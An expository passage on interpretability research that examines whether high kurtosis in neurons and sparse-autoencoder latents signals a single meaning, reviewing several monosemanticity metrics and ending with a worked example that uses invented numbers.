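Many units respond to one thing when they are strongly active and to other things when they are weakly active. Kurtosis mostly reflects the strong activations because it depends on fourth powers. For example, a unit might have a value of 10 on apostrophes, which make up one token in a thousand, and 2 on various unrelated words, which make up one in fifty.

| Share of the unit's | Apostrophes | Unrelated words |
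|---|---|---|
| Firings | 5% | 95% |
| Total activation | 20% | 80% |
| Sum of squares | 56% | 44% |
| Sum of fourth powers | 97% | 3% |

The unit's excess kurtosis is about 317, while an on-off unit that fired equally often on apostrophes alone would score about 43. The mixed unit scores higher because it responds more weakly to the unrelated words.

The weak activations matter when added together. Bricken and colleagues point out that in a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output scores is roughly proportional to its activation, so strong activations deserve more attention. By that standard, the relevant row of the table is total activation, and the unrelated words supply 80 per cent of it. Kurtosis gives the apostrophes far more weight than their effect on the output would justify.

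Interpreting a unit only from the texts that activate it most has the same weakness. Bricken and colleagues warn that it makes many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic. For their human evaluation, they divided each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them. An annotator who didn't know which units were neurons and which were latents scored how well each interval fitted an overall interpretation, up to a maximum of 14. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Even for latents, the stronger intervals fitted better than the weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this could happen when a latent's direction is slightly off, because other features would then affect its weaker activations.

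Cunningham and colleagues found a clear example in the residual stream of a small Pythia model. They examined one of the coordinates that had extreme values at an apostrophe in a test sentence. Apostrophes made up a large share of the tokens where this coordinate was strongest, but they accounted for very little of its variation at middle and lower values. By contrast, most activations of an SAE latent for apostrophes fell on apostrophes, and the weaker ones often fell on similar tokens, such as other punctuation.

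Cunningham and colleagues don't report the coordinate's kurtosis. It may not be high, because frequent moderate values raise the variance, which can lower kurtosis. The example still shows that a unit's extreme values can have a clear common cause even when most of its activity does not.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, separated the activations of single neurons in Llama-3.2-3B by category of text, such as business news and sports news, and measured the kurtosis within each category. The averages for five datasets ranged from 3.2 to 4.0, where a Gaussian has 3, so each category's activations formed something close to a bell curve. For the neurons that responded most strongly, the curves for different categories often had different centres and overlapped little.

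One neuron was most associated with science and technology, and texts near the middle of that category's range were typical examples. Technology stories about subscription plans and the stock exchange appeared near the top of the range, while texts near the bottom had elements of world news and sport. Someone who read only the top texts might have labelled the neuron a detector of the technology business.

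These kurtosis values describe one category at a time. The kurtosis over all inputs also depends on how common each category is. Suppose a neuron's activations form two bell curves of equal width, one for each of two categories, with centres four standard deviations apart. The neuron's excess kurtosis is −1.3 if the categories are equally common and 1.8 if one makes up only 1 per cent of the inputs.

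To test whether the ranges affect the model's behavior, Haider and colleagues also suppressed a neuron only when its value fell in the range for one category. This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other categories than suppressing the neuron entirely. The result is better evidence than the shape of the curves because it concerns how the model uses the values.

Their evidence that most of these neurons are polysemantic is weaker. They count a neuron as polysemantic if it ranks among the 30 per cent most active for more than one category. On a dataset of film reviews, the top groups for positive and negative reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent, compared with 30 per cent expected by chance. But a neuron that is strongly active on all text would be in both groups, and so would one that responds only to whether a text is about films.

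### Concept cells

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain cells that respond to very few of the pictures they test. Doctors sometimes implant electrodes in people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures, and researchers can use these to record single neurons while the patients look at pictures. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes a cell that responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but to almost none of the other pictures. Another responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Researchers now call these concept cells, and their activity across the pictures in a session has high kurtosis.

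However, a session covers only a tiny part of what a person can recognise. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used the recorded responses to estimate that a cell responds to about 0.54 per cent of things on average. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, a cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

A cell with exactly that response rate has a 58 per cent chance of responding to none of the 100 unrelated pictures in a session. If it does respond, the odds are about three to one that it responds to only one of them. In that case, if we treat the cell as an on-off unit, its excess kurtosis for the session is 95 and it looks like a detector of one person, even though dozens of untested pictures would also activate it.

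Some of the other things a unit responds to may be related. Later tests showed that the Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the TV series *Friends*. That could count as two meanings or as one broader meaning, and the cell's kurtosis would be the same either way.

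## Testing whether a unit responds to one kind of event

Two units with identical lists of activations can respond to different things, so testing whether a unit has one meaning requires looking at the inputs. The hard part is deciding which inputs count as the same kind of event. Researchers have done this by planting the features themselves, comparing inputs with a second model, or using labelled data or written descriptions, and each approach has produced its own scores.

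### Planted features

The problem is easiest with artificial data, because the researchers know every feature. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks to recover 512 features from 64-dimensional inputs. They switched on one feature at a time at full strength, recorded each neuron's activation h, and calculated

r = largest h / sum of all positive h.

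A neuron that responds to a single feature has r = 1, and one that responds equally to two has r = 0.5. Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic if r exceeded 0.999, though they say the exact cutoff is arbitrary. Networks with the same loss ranged from mostly polysemantic to mostly monosemantic, depending on the learning rate. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which probably act as thresholds against interference.

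This measure ignores how common each feature is. If a neuron responds equally to two features, r is 0.5 even if one of them causes 99 per cent of its firings. Many weak responses also lower r considerably. A neuron that responds at strength 1 to one feature and at 0.01 to each of the other 511 has an r of 0.16, although a low threshold would remove all the weak responses.

The synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso counts actual firings instead. It pairs each latent with the planted feature whose direction is closest to the latent's decoder direction, then treats the latent as a detector of that feature:

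precision = firings with the feature present / all firings

recall = firings with the feature present / all occurrences of the feature

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision can distinguish units that have the same kurtosis. Of the two on-off units with an excess kurtosis of 995, the one that responds to a single event has a precision of 1, and the one that responds to ten has a precision of 0.1. Recall doesn't distinguish them, because both units fire every time their matched event occurs.

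Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activation vectors contain enough information for better detectors. Letting more latents fire at once raised recall but lowered precision. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 scores.

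The benchmark counts any value above zero as a firing, so weak interference lowers precision as much as a strong response to the wrong feature. The SAEs have 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which makes a latent more likely to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch because they expect SAEs for real language models to have fewer latents than features too. The benchmark also assumes that features are simple directions, and they warn that real features may not be.

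*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes another experiment with planted features, in which the SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only the most common features, between 7 and 9 per cent of the total. The SAEs missed the rarest features, whose perfect detectors would have had the highest kurtosis.

### Similarity between activating inputs

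Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real model. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, instead measure whether the images that activate a unit resemble one another. They rescale the unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and use a separate image model, DINOv2, to turn each image into a vector. Their Monosemanticity Score is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit:

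MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ.

Here aₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between images n and m, and the sums run over all pairs of different images. (The formula that Pach and colleagues print divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Rare latents would then score almost zero, which doesn't fit the scores near 1 that they report.)

In a test of the score against human judgement, people saw the 16 strongest images for each of two units and chose the set that was more focused on one thing. Their choices agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two units' scores were almost equal and 94 per cent when they were far apart. This supports the score as a summary of the strongest images, but the participants didn't see the weaker ones.

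The score also depends on how broad a concept is. Suppose two images of the same narrow subject have a similarity of 0.8, and two images of different subjects have a similarity of 0.1. A latent that responds to one narrow subject scores 0.8, and one whose activation is split evenly between two subjects scores 0.45. If the split is 90 to 10, the score is 0.67. Images of a single broad concept, such as outdoor scenes, might have an average similarity of only 0.5, so a latent for that concept would score below the 90-to-10 mixture.

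In every layer Pach and colleagues tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE latents scored between 0.57 and 1. Thresholds could account for much of this gap. Suppose a neuron's values are Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, except that one image in a thousand shows a koala and has a value of 10. The lowest values are around −4, so after the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ordinary images have an average activation of about 0.29 and koala images have 1. Pairs of koala images then carry about 1/80,000 of the total weight, so the neuron's score is about the average similarity of random pairs of images. If we set all values below 5 to zero, only the koala images remain, and the score rises to the average similarity between them. Applying a threshold to a direction can therefore change this score enormously, as it can kurtosis.

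A latent that very rarely fires can also score close to 1 by firing on two nearly identical photographs. The score, like kurtosis, therefore has to be reported with the number of firings.

### Training on the score

Comparing every pair of images is slow, but Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found a way to avoid it. Let h be an image's vector, scaled to length 1, and let w be the sum of a·h over all images. Expanding the squared length of w gives the similarity of every pair, weighted by their activations, plus each image paired with itself. With u as the sum of the activations and v as the sum of their squares, the score is exactly

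MS = (|w|² − v) / (u² − v).

For 65,536 images, this reduced the calculation from 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds, which made the score fast enough to use in training. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues add a penalty equal to 1 minus the average score of the active latents in each batch.

Training directly on a score makes it less useful as an independent test, so class purity is more informative here. Class purity is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. The penalty raised it for every combination of image model and SAE type tested, in the best case from 0.152 to 0.723. In one SAE trained without the penalty, a latent looked like a polar-bear detector at its strongest activations but also responded weakly to sport and food. With the penalty, the latent responded mostly to bears across its whole activation range.

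*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) measures image similarity with the same model whose activations the SAE decomposes. This is partly circular, because a latent fires on inputs whose activation vectors point partly along its encoder direction, and this alone makes them similar in that model's space. For example, if every activating vector has length 1 and a component of 0.4 along that direction, two of them have an average similarity of 0.16 even if they are otherwise unrelated. Measuring similarity with a separate model avoids this particular problem.

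### Similarity between active latents

Another difficulty is that some image models give all images similar vectors. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. A latent that fired on images at random would therefore have a Monosemanticity Score of about 0.52 with CLIP's vectors and 0.07 with DINOv3's. Subtracting the average for random pairs would remove much of this difference.

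Filus and Pokuciński avoid image similarities altogether. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score describes each image by the set of latents active on it, where active means above the latent's average value in training. For two images with sets B₁ and B₂, the similarity is

number of latents in both sets / number of latents in either set.

A latent's score is the average of this similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it. A latent for bird wings should usually fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers, whereas a polysemantic latent should fire alongside a more varied set of latents.

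Across 54 SAEs, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.93. It exceeded 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs for DINOv3, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. The scores agree best where the image model introduces the least bias, but neither can be treated as ground truth for judging the other.

To test whether the scores predict something useful, Filus and Pokuciński trained a classifier on each SAE's latents, removed the latents most important for one class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. They then correlated the fall with the SAE's average score. With four latents removed, the correlations were:

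| Image model | Tversky score | Monosemanticity Score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The new score is better only for CLIP. Part of its correlation may come from how many latents each SAE allows to be active. Any two images that activate a latent have at least that latent in common. If ten latents are active on each image, the similarity is at least 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active latents, the minimum is about 0.008. This difference matters because the average score in one DINOv3 SAE was only 0.084. SAEs with few active latents also tended to lose more accuracy when a few latents were removed, so the number of active latents could produce a correlation by itself.

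The score also assumes that one concept appears in similar surroundings. A latent that responds only to the colour red would fire on cars, fruit and sunsets, and could score lower than a latent that responds to two things that usually appear together.

### Separating labelled categories

Labelled data make it possible to compare a unit's activations on different categories directly. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, estimate the distribution of a unit's activations for each of k categories. They then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the separate ones. It is 0 if all the distributions are identical and log₂ k if none of them overlap. The concept-separability score is

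D = √(divergence / log₂ k).

On a dataset with four categories of news, neurons in Gemma-2-2B had an average score of 0.366. Latents averaged 0.650 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.709 in one with about 65,000. The SAE latents had a higher average score than the neurons on all five datasets.

However, separating categories is different from responding to only one. A unit that takes the value 1 on world news, 2 on sport, 3 on business and 4 on technology gets a score of 1, although it responds to all four. A unit that fires on every sports story and nothing else would score only 0.64, because its distributions for the other three categories are identical.

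Fereidouni and colleagues deal with the second case by giving a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one category. But a latent that fires on only one story also scores 1. Wider SAEs have more latents that rarely fire, so some of their advantage may come from this rule. The score also depends on how specific the labels are. If the label is just "sport", a latent that responds to both tennis and ice hockey counts as responding to one category.

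The separation seems useful for changing a model's behaviour. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one category from the model's representation while leaving the others intact. When they reduced each activation according to how likely it was to come from the unwanted category, the method worked better on SAE latents than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. SAE latents did better in only 19 of 40 when the relevant units were switched off completely.

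### Specificity and sensitivity

Bricken and colleagues test a hypothesis about what each latent responds to, such as Arabic script. They call the latent specific if the context is usually present when it fires (precision), and sensitive if it usually fires when the context is present (recall). In medicine, specificity is instead the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative. By that definition, any latent that fires on one token in 1,000 would have a specificity of at least 99.9 per cent on text without the context, whatever it responded to.

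For each hypothesis, Bricken and colleagues built a simple rule that estimates how much more likely a string is in the proposed context than in ordinary text. For the Arabic latent, the correlation between the latent and the rule was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. Arabic script is about 620 times as common among the tokens that activate this latent as in the whole dataset. The latent sometimes didn't fire on Arabic text, for example on the prefix meaning "the", but another Arabic latent fired there instead. Such misses show that the two latents cover Arabic text between them, and they aren't evidence that either has several meanings. Bricken and colleagues therefore consider specificity (firing only in the proposed context) more important than sensitivity (firing whenever that context occurs) for ruling out polysemanticity.

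A rule can also miss text that the latent correctly identifies. Their rule for DNA sequences missed some that contained spaces or punctuation. The DNA latent fired on these, so its measured precision was too low. They also chose contexts that are easy to identify from the characters used, and they note that a rule for text about fantasy games, for example, would be much harder to write.

Setting the Arabic latent to zero also made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and forcing it to a high value made the model produce more of it. Such tests matter because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that even latents from untrained models can receive good descriptions.

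### Testing a description

When no simple rule exists, researchers can instead test a written description of the unit, as autointerpretability scores do. Zhang and Wang explain why this often fails for rare latents. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no firings. In such a sample, a judge who always predicts no firing gets every answer right, however bad the description is.

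Their alternative shows the judge three inputs, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's activation range, and asks it to rank them by activation. Random guessing is right one time in six. They tested it on 80 artificial units, each with a correct description and a false one that swapped the middle and high inputs. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 units. A test that predicts activations in fixed intervals did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

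A description can predict a polysemantic unit's activations perfectly by listing everything the unit responds to. "Mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" would accurately describe a latent with those two meanings, so someone still has to decide whether the description covers one kind of event.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure recall without a description. They show a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, ask for ten new texts of the same kind, and count how many activate it. In an SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of those they tested had an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

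The new texts were mostly good. Human judges who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79 per cent of those that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of other real examples. One known cause of a latent's failure to activate is feature absorption. For example, a latent for mathematics doesn't activate on algebra because a more specific latent activates instead.

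Sensitivity had almost no correlation with firing rate (−0.06), so spikiness due to rare firing is a poor predictor of sensitivity within the tested range. But the test leaves out the rarest latents because it needs 15 examples from two million tokens. An on-off latent at that limit has an excess kurtosis of about 133,000, so many of the units with the highest kurtosis remain untested.

### Scores for a whole SAE

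An average over all latents can hide a few that are active most of the time. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, an SAE in which most latents detect specific pairs of adjacent tokens and a few dense latents do nearly all the reconstruction. Suppose 15,000 latents each fire on one token in 100,000 and have an interpretability score of 0.9, while 1,000 others fire on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The average is 0.85, even though almost every latent active on a typical token scores 0.1.

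Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent's score s by its firing rate p:

weighted score = Σ ps / Σ p.

In the example, this is 0.10. Weighting latents by firing rate nearly reverses their ranking by kurtosis. An on-off latent with an excess kurtosis of 95 gets ten times the weight of one with 995.

In their experiments, the unweighted averages showed no clear pattern across types of SAE, while the weighted averages mostly fell as more latents were active at once. A weighted average describes what someone will usually see when inspecting a random token, so it gives little weight to a rare latent, even one that matters greatly when it fires. It can also lower an SAE's score for having frequent latents whose meaning nobody has worked out yet. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that these frequent latents span a similar space across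 random initializations of SAE training, but the individual latents differ. It may therefore be better to interpret some of them together.

Zhang and Wang's "atomic interpretable unit" framework sets five requirements for a whole set of latents, and monosemanticity is only one of them. Each latent should stand for one concept, and each concept should have one latent. The set should also cover all the relevant concepts, contain no dead latents, and have only a few latents active on any input.

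Zhang and Wang also used the ranking test to find that latents with the largest share of the total activation are less interpretable. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ordered all three inputs correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the top quarter of latents by that share and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The gap is small, and it wasn't significant for two of the seven types of SAE. But it persisted among latents with similar firing rates, so frequent firing alone doesn't explain it.

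Tests of individual latents miss cases where one concept is split across several latents, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. Requiring one latent per concept exposes these cases. In one SAE, a latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, with only 7 firings in common, so each looked fairly specific. But their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next token by a similar amount.

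### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how to test one high-kurtosis latent. Suppose we record its activation over ten million tokens and find an excess kurtosis of about 19,100.

The first step is to count the firings. The latent fires 2,000 times across 900 documents, and its strongest firing contributes only 0.6 per cent of the sum of fourth powers, so the high kurtosis doesn't come from a single stray activation or one unusual document.

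The latent's kurtosis is very high, but not unusual for a latent that fires this rarely. A latent that fired equally often but always at the same strength would have an excess kurtosis of 4,995, so variation in firing strength raises the figure almost fourfold. Among 200 latents from the same SAE that fired between 1,800 and 2,200 times, the median is 15,000, and our latent scores higher than 65 per cent of them.

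We can then divide the activation range into bands and draw 60 random firings from each, with at most one per document. We use 20 from each band to write a description and keep the other 40 for testing. If the strongest examples are page ranges in scientific citations, such as "112–119", we might write "a page range in a citation". We then mix the test examples with texts on which the latent didn't fire, and a judge who can't see the activations decides whether each one fits the description.

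| Strength | Typical value | Firings | Test examples that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 1 | 1,200 | 8 of 40 |
| 2 to 5 | 3.5 | 500 | 24 of 40 |
| 5 to 8 | 6.5 | 200 | 36 of 40 |
| Above 8 | 9 | 100 | 39 of 40 |

Because we took equal samples from bands of unequal size, we weighted each band's result by its number of firings. This gives a precision of 41 per cent, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Using only the strongest examples would have given 98 per cent. Page ranges account for 65 per cent of the latent's total activation and 92 per cent of its sum of fourth powers.

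To measure recall, we search for page ranges without using the latent. A pattern search finds 1,090 in the same text, and the latent fires on 150 of the 200 we check, or 75 per cent. This is consistent with the earlier result, since 41 per cent of 2,000 and 75 per cent of 1,090 both give about 820 firings on page ranges. If a pattern search were not possible, we could generate new examples, as Tian and colleagues did.

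Suppose that 31 of the 53 test examples that didn't match are sports scores such as "3–1" and the other 22 have no clear pattern. The latent is then better described as responding to two separate kinds of event, strongly to page ranges and weakly to sports scores. Broadening the description to "two numbers joined by a dash" would cover both and raise precision to 73 per cent. But the text contains 20,000 such pairs, including year ranges and phone numbers, and the latent fires on only 7 per cent of them.

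A threshold would be enough for some purposes. Counting only activations above 5 raises precision for page ranges to 93 per cent but lowers recall to 25 per cent.

The last step is to run the same test on some of the comparison latents. If ten of them have a median precision of 55 per cent, our latent is less specific than most latents that fire equally rarely, even though its kurtosis is higher than most of theirs.
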